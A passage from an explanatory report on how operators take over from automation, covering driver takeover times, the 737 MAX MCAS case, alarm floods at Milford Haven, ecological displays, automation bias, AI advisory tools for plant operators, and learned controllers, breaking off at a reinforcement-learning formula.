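| 2.7 seconds | 129 metres | Stops with 54 metres to spare |
| 4.5 seconds | 75 metres | Stops just short of the lorry |
| 5 seconds | 60 metres | Hits it at about 48 km/h |
| 7 seconds | None | Hits it at 108 km/h |

With 7 seconds to take over, a driver only 2.3 seconds slower than average would crash, but a designer who planned for the average driver would conclude that 7 seconds is ample.

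Takeover time in these studies usually ends when the driver first brakes or turns the wheel, but good control comes later. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds after a takeover to steer as steadily as usual. At 30 metres a second, the car travels more than a kilometre in that time. The driver's first movement may also be the wrong one. In an experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues in 2013, drivers who had 5 seconds' warning reacted sooner than drivers who had 7, but they generally made worse decisions. Urgency therefore shortens takeover time as it is usually measured, but can make the takeover worse.

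A driver who takes back control without a feel for the car's speed and position may also overcorrect, like the operator of the overheated vessel, and swing across the lane several times.

The editorial *Driving Automation and Autonomy* reports that drivers have taken over more successfully at their own pace than at the vehicle's. It attributes slow responses to the time attention needs to grow when demand suddenly increases. In a 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 drivers took over without any urgency, and their times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. This supports the gradual handovers of the one-system view, but a car can give 26 seconds' notice only of events it can predict, such as the end of a motorway, and not of a lorry shedding its load.

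### The four seconds in the Boeing 737 MAX safety case

The pilots of the two Boeing 737 MAX airliners that crashed in 2018 and 2019 were flying by hand, not watching an autopilot, when software called MCAS pushed the nose down. MCAS was meant to adjust how the aircraft handled, but it was acting on a false reading from one sensor. Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that a pilot would recognise and counter such a movement within about 4 seconds.

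MCAS acted by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees a second. If a pilot took 4 seconds to stop it, the stabiliser would already have moved 1.1 degrees, and after just over 9 seconds it would have moved the full 2.5. The pilot could reverse the movement with a switch on the control column, but if the false reading continued, MCAS started again 5 seconds after the pilot released the switch.

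Boeing assumed that pilots would respond quickly, so it classed an unwanted activation as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". The highest grade would have ruled out a design that depended on one sensor, because US rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. A US House committee found that Boeing had evidence against the assumption. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

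Boeing had also tested the pilots' response under unrealistic conditions. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the simulator moved the stabiliser but did not reproduce the sensor failure that would cause this in flight. A failed sensor also triggered a stall warning that shook the control column, as well as alerts that the speed and height readings were unreliable. The crews in the accidents therefore faced several possible explanations, and their manuals did not mention MCAS.

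On the Lion Air flight in October 2018, the captain countered the nose-down movements more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft crashed about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The crew had far more than 4 seconds to respond, and the captain had repeatedly made the right first movement. But they had not diagnosed the fault, so they did not know to switch off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser. Another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor after several nose-down movements and landed safely.

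The Ethiopian Airlines crew in March 2019 had read the advice Boeing issued after the first crash, and they switched off the motor. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the manual wheel too hard to turn. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. The time they needed included time for the aircraft to respond, and they ran out of time before finishing a procedure that would have worked earlier.

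Boeing's repair reduced what the pilots had to do. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once for each event and cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilot can counter with the control column. Pilots also train for its failure in a simulator. All of the views can accept these changes, but the changes most weaken the case for relying on a person as the last safeguard. The pilots in the accidents were qualified and had a strong incentive to act, and one crew had some warning. A designer who relies on a response time should justify it with evidence from slow, surprised crews with all the alarms sounding, because an average from prepared crews leaves out the conditions in which the response will matter.

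### Does more automation make takeover worse?

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments to try to establish that people take over less well with each increase in automation. They called this expected pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. If the pattern held, a designer could choose how much to automate by weighing the improvement in routine work against the poorer handling of emergencies.

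The experiments covered very different tasks, so the team compared rankings. For each experiment, they ranked the versions of the system from least to most automated, then ranked the versions by their results, treating two as tied if their results did not differ by a statistically significant amount. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means that more automation always went with a higher result, −1 means that it always went with a lower one, and 0 means no consistent direction.

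| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The trade-off was sharpest when automation went from interpreting information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Only two of the six measured performance after a failure, and both came from the same group in Berlin, so the second figure is much less reliable than it looks. It is still the best experimental support for the view that a person must decide. The resulting advice was to keep people involved in choosing actions wherever a return to manual work would have serious consequences.

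Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study the control rooms of nuclear plants, object in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. The predicted pattern mostly disappeared across these four experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the predictions may hold for simple work that students can learn in a few hours.

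The four experiments are weak evidence in either direction. One had six participants and another had three for each version of the automation. Because the method counts every non-significant difference as a tie, a small experiment will usually produce a correlation of zero whether or not automation matters.

Jamieson and Skraaning were replying to Kaber, who had defended levels of automation in the same journal while admitting that experimental results on them often conflicted. They say he argued for keeping the levels because they are useful to designers and because nobody should discard them until there is something better. Kaber's remedy was to describe each level in more detail, including what people do at that level when things go well and when they go badly. For example, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he proposed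 that drivers of conditionally automated cars should do more of the navigation and monitoring than the industry's standard definition requires.

Jamieson and Skraaning answer that a model that predicts poorly is not useful, least of all for equipment that lives depend on. More detail would require far more data on human performance, which researchers have been requesting since the 1950s and still do not have. They also cite several airlines that wrote policies around a ladder of automation levels and later dropped them, because pilots can combine an autopilot, automatic throttle and flight computer in ways that do not form a ladder. In another of their examples, a speaker at a 2014 workshop on automated drilling asked whether anyone had found the levels useful, and nobody had.

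On the second reason, they are more persuasive about science than about design. Scientists can reject a theory without a replacement, but engineers still have to decide how to divide the work. Thomas Sheridan, who helped invent the levels, said in the same debate that such design would remain "a matter mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error." Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, took a middle position, arguing that the trade-off model could meet some of Kaber's concerns if researchers simplified parts of it and elaborated others.

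### The experiment with nuclear operators

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the pattern on professionals in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Eight crews of three licensed operators worked in a full simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. Each crew followed procedures by hand and with each of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system.

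Each scenario began with a routine test of the plant's pressure relief system, which took about half an hour. One relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to block its line by closing a second valve. Then came a disturbance, such as a leak or a pump failure, during which an open relief valve would let the plant cool too fast and lose coolant. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, which exposed the stuck valve again.

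The degree of automation did not significantly affect the crews' workload or how well they dealt with the failure. Their situation awareness improved with more automation, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in situation awareness.

| | Pooled experiments (2014) | Nuclear simulator (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Mostly students | Licensed operators |
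| Size | 18 experiments, some very small | 8 crews of 3, each in 4 conditions |
| Tasks | Mostly simplified laboratory tasks | Realistic plant procedures and faults |
| What failed | The automation | A valve in the plant |
| Routine performance | Better with more automation | Not measured |
| Performance after failure | Worse with more automation | No significant difference |
| Situation awareness | Lower with more automation | Higher with more automation |

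Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections to Jamieson and Skraaning's study. The most important is that the procedure system never failed. It kept helping while a valve stuck, so better help might well have led to a better response. A proper test would have had the system stop or recommend a wrong step. The other objections are that the study did not measure routine performance, that eight crews may be too few to show a difference, that the measure of situation awareness was unsuitable, and that Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the opinions of the operators, who had reported more trouble with being out of the loop as automation increased.

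Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios in the same series, which raised the statistical power to 94%, and again found no effect on response time or performance. This largely answers the objection about statistical power, at least for effects of the size they set out to detect. They suggest that the operators' opinions may have been a reaction to unfamiliar equipment. That may be so, but the operators would also be the first to notice a problem that eight crews' response times were too variable to show.

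Each side is partly right about what failed. The stuck valve prevented the procedure system from moving to its next step, so the automation did stop helping at that point. Many real failures are like this. MCAS, for example, ran as its programmers intended, but on a false sensor reading. But an operator who can see that a valve is open faces an easier problem than one whose computer shows it as closed. The study therefore gives some reassurance about automation that stops at a fault, but very little about automation that gives confident, wrong advice.

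The measure of situation awareness is the weakest part of the study. At the end of each scenario, operators rated how important each of eight plant measurements had been, and the researchers counted how often these ratings agreed with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues reply that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Crews had also had time to work out what had happened by the end of the scenario. Jamieson and Skraaning respond that the valve had been a problem throughout, so operators did not have to reconstruct a passing event, and that stopping a realistic scenario to ask questions would disturb the work. Both of these points are reasonable, but a takeover depends on what the crew knows at the moment of failure, and the researchers did not record that.

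To settle the dispute, a study would need licensed crews, realistic work and a failure of the automation itself. Half the crews would use a system that interprets the plant's state and leaves the choice of action to them. The other half would use one that also chooses and carries out the action. After working correctly for hours or days, the system would make one mistake, such as reporting that an open valve had closed. Each crew could take part only once, because they would be expecting a second failure. The researchers would measure the crews' routine work before the mistake and, shortly before it, ask them a few questions about current readings. They would then compare how long each crew took to make the first correct action, and to reach stable control, with the time available.

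Such a study would need about 26 crews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a large difference between them. With three operators per crew, that is 156 operators in total. Detecting a medium-sized difference with the same probability would take 64 crews in each group. No single plant has that many, so several utilities would have to share the work.

Researchers could start more cheaply by building on a programme at the NRC that collects data from novices, former operators and current operators on tasks specific to nuclear plants. They could use novices to find which failures and degrees of automation produce the largest differences, then test licensed crews only on those. If the differences shrank steadily from novices to former operators to current crews, experience would explain most of the disagreement. If current crews also missed the false report about the valve, the plants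 in the earlier study were safer than their operators' situation awareness scores could show, because the procedure system had never given anyone false information.

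## Do alarms, displays and AI advice help operators under time pressure?

Operators who have to take over a process rely on its alarms and displays to find the fault. At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, the alarms and displays made this harder. On 24 July 1994 a lightning strike started a fire and upset several units, but the operators kept the catalytic cracking unit running. The control system showed the outlet valve on one of the unit's vessels as open when it was shut, so liquid kept flowing in but could not get out. About five hours after the storm, liquid overfilled the flare system, which burns off waste gas, and broke a corroded pipe. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people, none of them seriously.

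HSE's investigation found that two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. Many of the alarms were unnecessary, the important ones did not stand out, and the displays gave no overview of the process. The operators had no clear reason to look for a shut valve, although the five hours they had should have been ample time to find one.

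### How many alarms an operator can handle

In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than an operator can read and act on them. The American standard ISA-18.2 defines a flood as starting at about 10 alarms in 10 minutes for one operator and ending when the rate falls below 5 in 10 minutes. In normal running, about one alarm every 10 minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and about two is the most an operator can manage. The alarms at Milford Haven, even if shared equally between two people, arrived at more than 12 times the flood threshold for each person.

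These limits are rules of thumb, since ten alarms from one failed pump may need fewer responses than three unrelated alarms. But a high alarm count is a good indicator that an operator will start to miss things, and engineers can measure it without knowing what the operator was thinking.

One remedy is to suppress alarms the operator doesn't need, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that somebody has deliberately switched off. If five of the 275 alarms matter, and one operator spends 15 seconds on each alarm in no particular order, the operator gets through 44 in 11 minutes and has a 16% chance of reaching any given important one. If a filter hides 90% of the unimportant alarms and, by mistake, 5% of the important ones, about 32 alarms remain, and the operator has time for all of them.

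| Alarms in 11 minutes | Chance that an important alarm gets attention, without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| 275 | 16% | 95% |
| 3 | 100% | 95% |

A filter that helps the operator during an alarm flood also hides one important alarm in 20 when there are few alarms and the operator could have read them all. Strong suppression therefore makes sense only during a flood. Even then, the filter must be based on the plant's actual state. At Milford Haven, a filter that relied on the valve's indicated position could have hidden the alarms that contradicted it.

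Ranking is safer in this respect because every alarm stays on the list, so a mistake delays an alarm instead of removing it. Ranking helps only if few alarms have the top rank. Industry guidance suggests about 5%, which would have been 14 of the 275 alarms at Milford Haven, or three and a half minutes' work at 15 seconds each. If half of them had the top rank, the operator would again have too many to handle.

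*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants ran a simulated chemical plant with 80 possible alarms. In one comparison, some participants saw alarms in yellow, orange or red according to priority, and others saw every alarm in white. A follow-up by the same team, *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (2024), reports that people with white alarms reacted more slowly, acknowledged more alarms and sometimes worked through the wrong procedure before returning to the right one.

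Even with ranking, none of the participants in the hardest scenario could follow a supervisor's instruction to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the rest. An alarm that keeps flashing or sounding takes attention even from someone who knows it can wait. This favours suppressing some alarms in the worst floods, provided that operators can call up the hidden ones.

### Displays that show the limits of the process

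Each alarm signals that a single reading has crossed a threshold, and the operator has to work out how the readings fit together. Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed ecological interface design in the late 1980s and early 1990s to reduce that work. The designer identifies the physical laws and limits that govern the process, such as the rule that liquid flowing in must either flow out or accumulate. The display draws those relationships as shapes, so an operator can see without calculating when something breaks them. It also links the purpose of the plant to the individual pumps and valves, so an operator who sees too much liquid accumulating can trace the problem to the valve responsible.

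For a tank, the relationship is

rate of rise = (inflow − outflow) / area of the tank

A designer could draw the inflow as a bar along the top of the display and the outflow as a bar along the bottom, then join their ends with a line. The line is vertical when the flows are equal, and it leans further as the gap between them grows. Beside it, the display would show the tank to scale, with the fuel surface, the overflow and a red line at the last level from which the operator could still prevent a spill. The distance of that red line below the overflow is

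rate of rise × (time to carry out the action + time for the valve to close)

In the fuel-tank example, carrying out the action takes 1 minute and the valve takes 3 minutes, so the red line would move when the flow changed.

| | Slower flow | Faster flow |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional reading | 60 cm below overflow | 60 cm below overflow |
| Rate of rise | 4 cm a minute | 40 cm a minute |
| Red line | 16 cm below overflow | 160 cm below overflow |
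| What the operator sees | Fuel 44 cm below the red line, so 11 minutes to decide | Fuel already 1 metre above the red line |

A conventional gauge gives the same reading in both cases. The ecological display shows that only the slower flow leaves the operator time to think. It could also reveal a stuck gauge, because the line between the flow bars would lean while the fuel surface stayed still. After Milford Haven, HSE recommended overview displays that included summaries of mass and volume balances where appropriate. Such a summary could have shown liquid entering the vessel for hours with none leaving.

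In a 2008 experiment, Catherine Burns and colleagues had licensed nuclear operators use ecological displays, traditional displays and another advanced design in a full simulator. The operators' procedures covered some of the scenarios but not others. The ecological displays improved situation awareness in the scenarios without a procedure, mainly while the operators were detecting the problem. They brought no consistent improvement in the other scenarios, and operators sometimes did worse with them.

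That pattern fits the method's purpose, since operators with a good procedure have less need to reason about mass and energy. It also makes ecological displays a useful complement to automatic trips, which cover the failures that engineers foresaw. But the experiment's main finding was about awareness, and operators who understand a fault sooner may still act too late. The displays also need reliable flow readings, which a plant with few sensors may not have.

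### AI advice in a simulated chemical plant

Advice goes further than a display by telling the operator what to do. Amazu and colleagues ran their full experiment on a simulated plant that produces formaldehyde from methanol and air, with 92 people in four groups of 23.

| Group | Alarms | Procedures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unranked | On paper |
| 2 | Ranked | On paper |
| 3 | Ranked | On screen |
| 4 | Ranked | On screen, with AI suggestions |

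Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering. They had an hour of training and then about an hour to work through three scenarios of increasing difficulty:

- An automatic pressure controller on the methanol tank fails, and the operator has to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand.
- The main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a backup that starts slowly, and meanwhile reduce the pump's power to stop the pressure falling too fast.
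- A temperature controller fails, manual adjustment does not work either, and alarms flood in. The operator has to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating while a colleague repairs the fault on site.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compared people who had AI suggestions with people who had only the on-screen procedures. They report groups of 25 and 23 but a total of 47.

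The AI system combines two methods. An influence diagram, which is a network of probabilities and values that engineers built from the plant's physical equations, estimates which fault has occurred and compares the possible actions. For an action a, it calculates the expected value

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) · P(h | readings)

In this formula, h is a possible fault, P is its probability given the readings, and U is the value of taking the action if h is the actual fault. The system recommends the action with the highest total.

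As an example with invented figures, suppose there is an 80% chance that the nitrogen controller has failed and a 20% chance that the nitrogen supply has. Adjusting the flow by hand does no harm if the controller has failed, but 100 units of harm if the supply has. Switching to the backup does 10 units of harm either way. The expected harm is then 20 for adjusting by hand and 10 for switching, so the system recommends switching. If the chance that the controller has failed is 95%, adjusting by hand is better because its expected harm falls to 5.

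The diagram can recommend only a range for a setting. A second program, which learned by trial and error in simulation, supplies an exact number, and the operator sees that number only if it falls inside the diagram's range. This is a sensible precaution against odd suggestions from a program that is hard to inspect, but it does not help if the diagram has misidentified the fault.

| Measure | Group with AI suggestions |
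|---|---|
| Time to first action, to last action and to recovery | Shorter |
| Accuracy against the written procedure | Higher |
| Number of alarms | Lower |
| Workload as participants rated it | Lower |
| Situation awareness | Lower |
| Final outcome for the plant | Nearly the same |

The detailed results show that situation awareness fell with the AI, although the abstract reports that it rose. Participants with the AI did significantly worse on questions asked during the scenarios, but the groups' ratings of their own awareness after each scenario did not differ significantly. The answers during the scenarios matter more for a takeover. Eye-tracking showed that people with the AI concentrated more on its suggestions than on the procedures, and working through a procedure may give people a better understanding of the situation.

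The time savings were statistically significant in the two easier scenarios but not in the third, which had the alarm flood. In that scenario, people with AI suggestions were less accurate and rated their workload higher than in the easier ones. The recommended cooling temperature kept swinging, so following it required constant, abrupt adjustments.

Some programs recommend the best setting for the current moment, on the assumption that it will be applied immediately. An operator who takes several seconds to read the number, find the control and enter the number is correcting a state that has already passed, like the operator of the overheated vessel. Abbas and colleagues accept that the program needs to account for this delay. They also suggest letting the system act by itself, with the operator's confirmation, when events move too fast for anyone to follow its advice. An alternative is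 to recommend a steadier setting that is slightly worse in theory but that a person can hold.

Participants in Amazu and colleagues' study often failed to use the AI's suggestions as intended. They overlooked new suggestions, skipped steps or forgot to press the button that acknowledged them. Many preferred the on-screen procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time for the full procedure, which may be the best use for it. Others tried to follow both, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI. One participant who ignored the suggestions and failed still reported more trust in the AI than a participant who had relied on it, so trust ratings are a poor guide to whether people use the AI.

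Ordinary details of the display also mattered. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue.

The experiment is good evidence that AI suggestions can help trained students handle fairly simple faults faster. It is weak evidence about experienced operators, who may need less help and may be better at spotting bad advice. The system's advice was close to ideal in these scenarios, so the experiment could not show what happens when the advice is wrong.

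### Predicting which operators will fail

Abbas and colleagues also tried to predict from the records which participants would fail in the alarm flood, and reported an accuracy of 95.8%. They used a hidden Markov model, which treats a series of observations as the product of a few unseen states. The model assigned each second of the exercise to one of three states, based on the plant readings, the alarms and the participant's actions. They found that one state appeared in the records of participants who failed, for example by letting the reactor overheat, but not in the records of those who succeeded.

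The 95.8% is therefore the accuracy with which this state identified failing participants in one scenario, not the share of alarms that people handled correctly or of AI suggestions that were right. Abbas and colleagues do not describe testing the finished model on a separate group of people. They also chose which state meant failure after seeing who had failed, so the accuracy would probably be lower with new operators or another plant.

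If failures were rare, most of the model's warnings would be wrong, the same problem that rare targets caused in the Patriot example. Suppose operators failed in 10 out of 1,000 plant upsets, and the model flagged 95.8% of those who were about to fail and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the others. It would flag about 10 real failures and 42 false ones, so four out of five warnings would be wrong.

A false warning might be harmless if it only made a supervisor check the process, but it would matter more if it led an overloaded operator to reconsider a correct action. The benefit of a true warning depends on how much time is left when it arrives. Abbas and colleagues show some cases in which the model signalled failure well in advance, but a plant would need to know how often the signal came early enough for someone to intervene.

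### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias means following a machine's advice when other available evidence shows it is wrong. It includes acting on a false warning and failing to act because the machine has raised no warning. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for both errors with 80 students in a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges that they knew were always correct. Half also had a computer that monitored the gauges and was usually right.

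When the computer did not flag an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When it recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students using it responded correctly 35% of the time. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had already found the same tendency in airline pilots working alone, most of whom shut down an engine after a false fire warning that other instruments did not support.

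The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes this worse, though it seems likely to, since checking advice takes time and accepting it takes almost none. Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey published two experiments in 2022 in which people looked for dangerous items in X-ray images of luggage, with either 9 or 4.5 seconds per image. When the computer gave its advice before people inspected the image, the shorter time harmed their performance about as much as it did without a computer. When the advice came after they had inspected it, the shorter time no longer harmed performance. In most cases, though, the person and computer together did worse than the computer alone.

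A 2025 study by Emely Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate how much of a tissue sample consisted of tumour cells, first alone and then with AI advice. The AI improved their results overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct initial estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger, because the experts moved further towards the wrong advice.

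Both studies suggest that people should form their own view before they see the machine's advice. For an operator, this is practical only when there is time to do the diagnosis twice. At the tank's slower flow, the operator could note a likely cause after two minutes and then look at the AI's answer, but the faster flow leaves no time to delay the advice.

Whether advice is worth having overall depends on how often it is wrong. Let b be the improvement in the operator's chance of success when the advice is right, c the reduction when it is wrong, and w the share of cases in which it is wrong. The advice helps on average if

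w < b / (b + c)

Suppose operators save the process in 70% of cases without advice, 90% with correct advice and 30% with wrong advice. Then b is 20 points and c is 40, so the advice helps if it is wrong less than a third of the time. A good system can easily meet that standard in familiar faults. The standard may be much harder to meet in unusual faults, where operators are least sure what to do and the system has the fewest past cases to learn from. An average over all faults can hide this difference.

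### Whether explanations are worth the time

An explanation could help operators reject wrong advice, but reading it takes time. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 120-word explanation takes 30 seconds. That is a small part of the 15 minutes available at the slower flow, but a third of the 90 seconds available at the faster one.

Even without a deadline, explanations don't reliably help people tell good AI advice from bad. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. But in experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in which people solved mazes with AI help, explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze.

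This gives control room designers a fairly clear rule that AI advice should cite facts the operator can check. The operator can hardly check "Close valve 3, because the flow pattern resembles earlier overfills", but can check "Close valve 3, because the transfer ended at 14:10 and fuel is still entering", since both facts are visible on the display. An ecological display could point to such facts by highlighting the line that leans when it should be vertical.

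Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested several forms of AI help on logic puzzles, with and without time pressure. Time pressure changed which forms were most useful, and people who tended to over-rely on AI used them differently from others. A single form of help is therefore unlikely to suit every operator and deadline.

Recent trials don't show whether explaining the AI's advice helps operators under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues varied the time but not the explanation. In the formaldehyde plant study, participants who found the AI easier to understand also tended to have better situation awareness. But every participant with AI advice saw the same kind of suggestion, so people who understood the plant better may simply have found the suggestions easier to understand.

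### Language-model assistants

Language models are attractive for searching procedures and old incident reports because operators can ask questions in ordinary words. On 18 August 2026, the California company Atomic Canyon and three industry bodies made such an assistant, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), available to the US nuclear fleet. According to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), Atomic Canyon developed and validated it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the Electric Power Research Institute and the Nuclear Energy Institute.

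World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes NIVA, which consists of two tools. One answers questions using regulations, standards and technical reports. The other finds past events that resemble a problem, even if the records use different words. Plants tried the tools for six months before the launch, and early users included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors. Atomic Canyon trained the underlying search models on more than 53 million pages from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It is also developing a troubleshooting tool and planned to start a pilot before the end of 2026.

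According to IEEE Spectrum, as quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), the AI assistant NIVA and the models of a competitor, Nuclearn, report to humans and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations." Much of the work they speed up is paperwork, such as finding out how a plant solved a similar problem years ago. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, expects people to keep making the operating decisions for a very long time, according to 凤凰网's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese account of the IEEE Spectrum article.

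In this kind of work, an engineer can usually recover from a wrong answer by opening the document and checking. The six-month pilot is therefore reasonable preparation for what NIVA does now. But it provides little evidence that a language model would help a crew in the first minutes of an accident, which is closer to what a troubleshooting tool might eventually have to do.

*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned assistant from Warsaw University of Technology that would help operators of a particle detector at CERN, the European physics laboratory, work faster. If this detector stops, the whole experiment stops collecting data. At first the assistant would only read alarms, measurements and approved documents. Later it could propose a few pre-approved commands, such as resetting a set of circuit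 boards. The operator would see exactly what the command would do and have to confirm it, and ordinary software would block it if the equipment were in the wrong state.

Mermer and colleagues also plan to attach the source, version and date to each answer and to remove outdated procedures from the assistant's library. They want 95% of answers to arrive within a few seconds and plan to compare how long diagnosis takes with and without the assistant. This is a good plan for a trial, but they have no results yet.

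### Limiting advice by the operator's mental state

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes an assistant for nuclear control rooms that would adjust its behaviour to the operator's estimated workload and chance of error. One part of the system diagnoses the event and finds the relevant steps on the operator's screens. Another simulates the operator's perception, memory and movements to predict how long the steps will take. A language model estimates how likely the operator is to make a mistake in the circumstances. A final "safety gate" combines these estimates.

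If the risk is low, the gate may let the system give minor help with finding the right screen. If the operator seems overloaded or likely to make an error, the system can only suggest actions and explain the risk, and the operator has to approve them.

This protects the operator's authority, but the operator has to read and approve the most when the system estimates that they have the least attention to spare. Rouse's objection to letting people hand over control when they need help applies here too. It might be better for the assistant to show an overloaded operator only one short recommendation, with a fixed automatic trip if nobody responds.

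The estimate of the time needed is more immediately useful. Following US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance, Xiao and colleagues assume that operators' times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a spread of 0.28. If m is the median time that people need and A is the time they have, the chance that they finish too late is

P = 1 − Φ( ln(A/m) / 0.28 )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. At the tank's slower flow, the operator needs 11 minutes and the valve 3, so the operator has 12 of the 15 minutes. If 11 minutes is the median, the chance of being too late is 38%. If the alarm sounds at 120 cm below the overflow, the operator has 27 minutes and the chance falls below 0.1%.

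The same calculation can include the assistant's own delay. Xiao and colleagues report that their language model's risk analysis can take up to 150 seconds. If the operator spends 30 seconds asking a question, waits that long for the answer, and reads it for a minute, up to four minutes pass before any further diagnosis.

| Assistant | Diagnosis after reading | Operator's median time | Chance of being too late |
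|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 minutes | 11 minutes | 38% |
| Answers in 5 seconds and halves the diagnosis | 3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 21% |
| Answers in 150 seconds and halves the diagnosis | 3 minutes | 12 minutes | 50% |
| Answers in 5 seconds but doesn't help | 6 minutes | 12.6 minutes | 57% |

An assistant that halves diagnosis time can therefore make a spill more likely if it answers slowly. The operator could recover some of the lost time by working while waiting, but people who expect an answer may stop looking for one themselves. At the faster flow, the tank would overflow a minute before a 150-second analysis finished. Xiao and colleagues recognise that the system needs to be faster and suggest smaller models that run on site.

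They tried the system on a reactor simulator with three students, though they later refer to six participants. They report that its predictions closely matched how long the students took and how hard the students found the work. They did not test whether the assistant helped anyone operate the reactor more safely. The students were also following a known shutdown procedure, with a checklist that eliminated skipped steps, so the trial contained little of the confusion that the system is meant to detect.

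### A trial that would settle the matter

A useful trial would give licensed operators faults with known deadlines and measure whether they made the process safe in time. All crews would have well-ranked alarms and the best available display, because fixing a bad display costs less than adding an AI assistant to compensate for it. Half the crews would also have the assistant, running at its real speed. Some deadlines would leave a few minutes to spare and others almost none.

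After several faults in which the assistant was right, each crew would face one in which the assistant confidently named the wrong cause and a reliable gauge contradicted its advice. If 70% of crews without the assistant and 30% of crews with it handled that fault successfully, a trial with about 21 crews in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a gain from 70% to 90% when the assistant was right would take about 59 crews in each group because the difference is smaller, although each crew could be tested on several faults of this kind. Half the crews with the assistant could also see a one-line reason for its advice, to test whether this helped them catch the mistake in time.

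These results would give b and c for each deadline. Estimating the assistant's error rate, w, would require a much larger set of faults, because a few staged mistakes don't measure how often it makes real ones. Plants could collect that evidence safely by running the assistant in the background during simulator exercises and real upsets, recording what it would have advised and when, and comparing this with the cause engineers later established.

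## How far can an AI controller be trusted to act alone?

Unlike an assistant that runs in the background, which does no harm when it is wrong, a controller that acts alone may move a valve before anyone notices its mistake. Engineers therefore have to find such mistakes beforehand or limit the damage they can cause.

Both tasks are easier with a conventional controller. The most common type, the PID controller, adds up three corrections: one proportional to the current error, one to the accumulated error, and one to how fast the error is changing. An engineer chooses a number to scale each correction, can read those numbers years later, and can calculate from them how much delay the controller will tolerate, as with the overheated vessel. A learned controller gets its rule from data or practice in a simulator. The rule may consist of thousands or millions of numbers that mean little individually.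 Engineers can run the controller and watch what it does, but they usually cannot tell from the numbers what it would do in a state they have not tried.

Suppose a controller learns to fill a fuel tank at 4 cm a minute. The valve takes 3 minutes to close, so the level can rise another 12 cm after the controller starts to close it. The controller learns to start closing the valve when 20 cm are left, and it never spills in training. At 40 cm a minute, the level can rise another 120 cm, so the same rule causes a spill. More practice at 4 cm a minute would not reveal the problem. An engineer writing the rule by hand could make the same mistake, but a colleague could see the 20 cm in the settings and ask what fill rate it was meant for.

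### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score called a reward after each one, and adjusts its rule to raise the total. The total usually gives less weight to later rewards:

R = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

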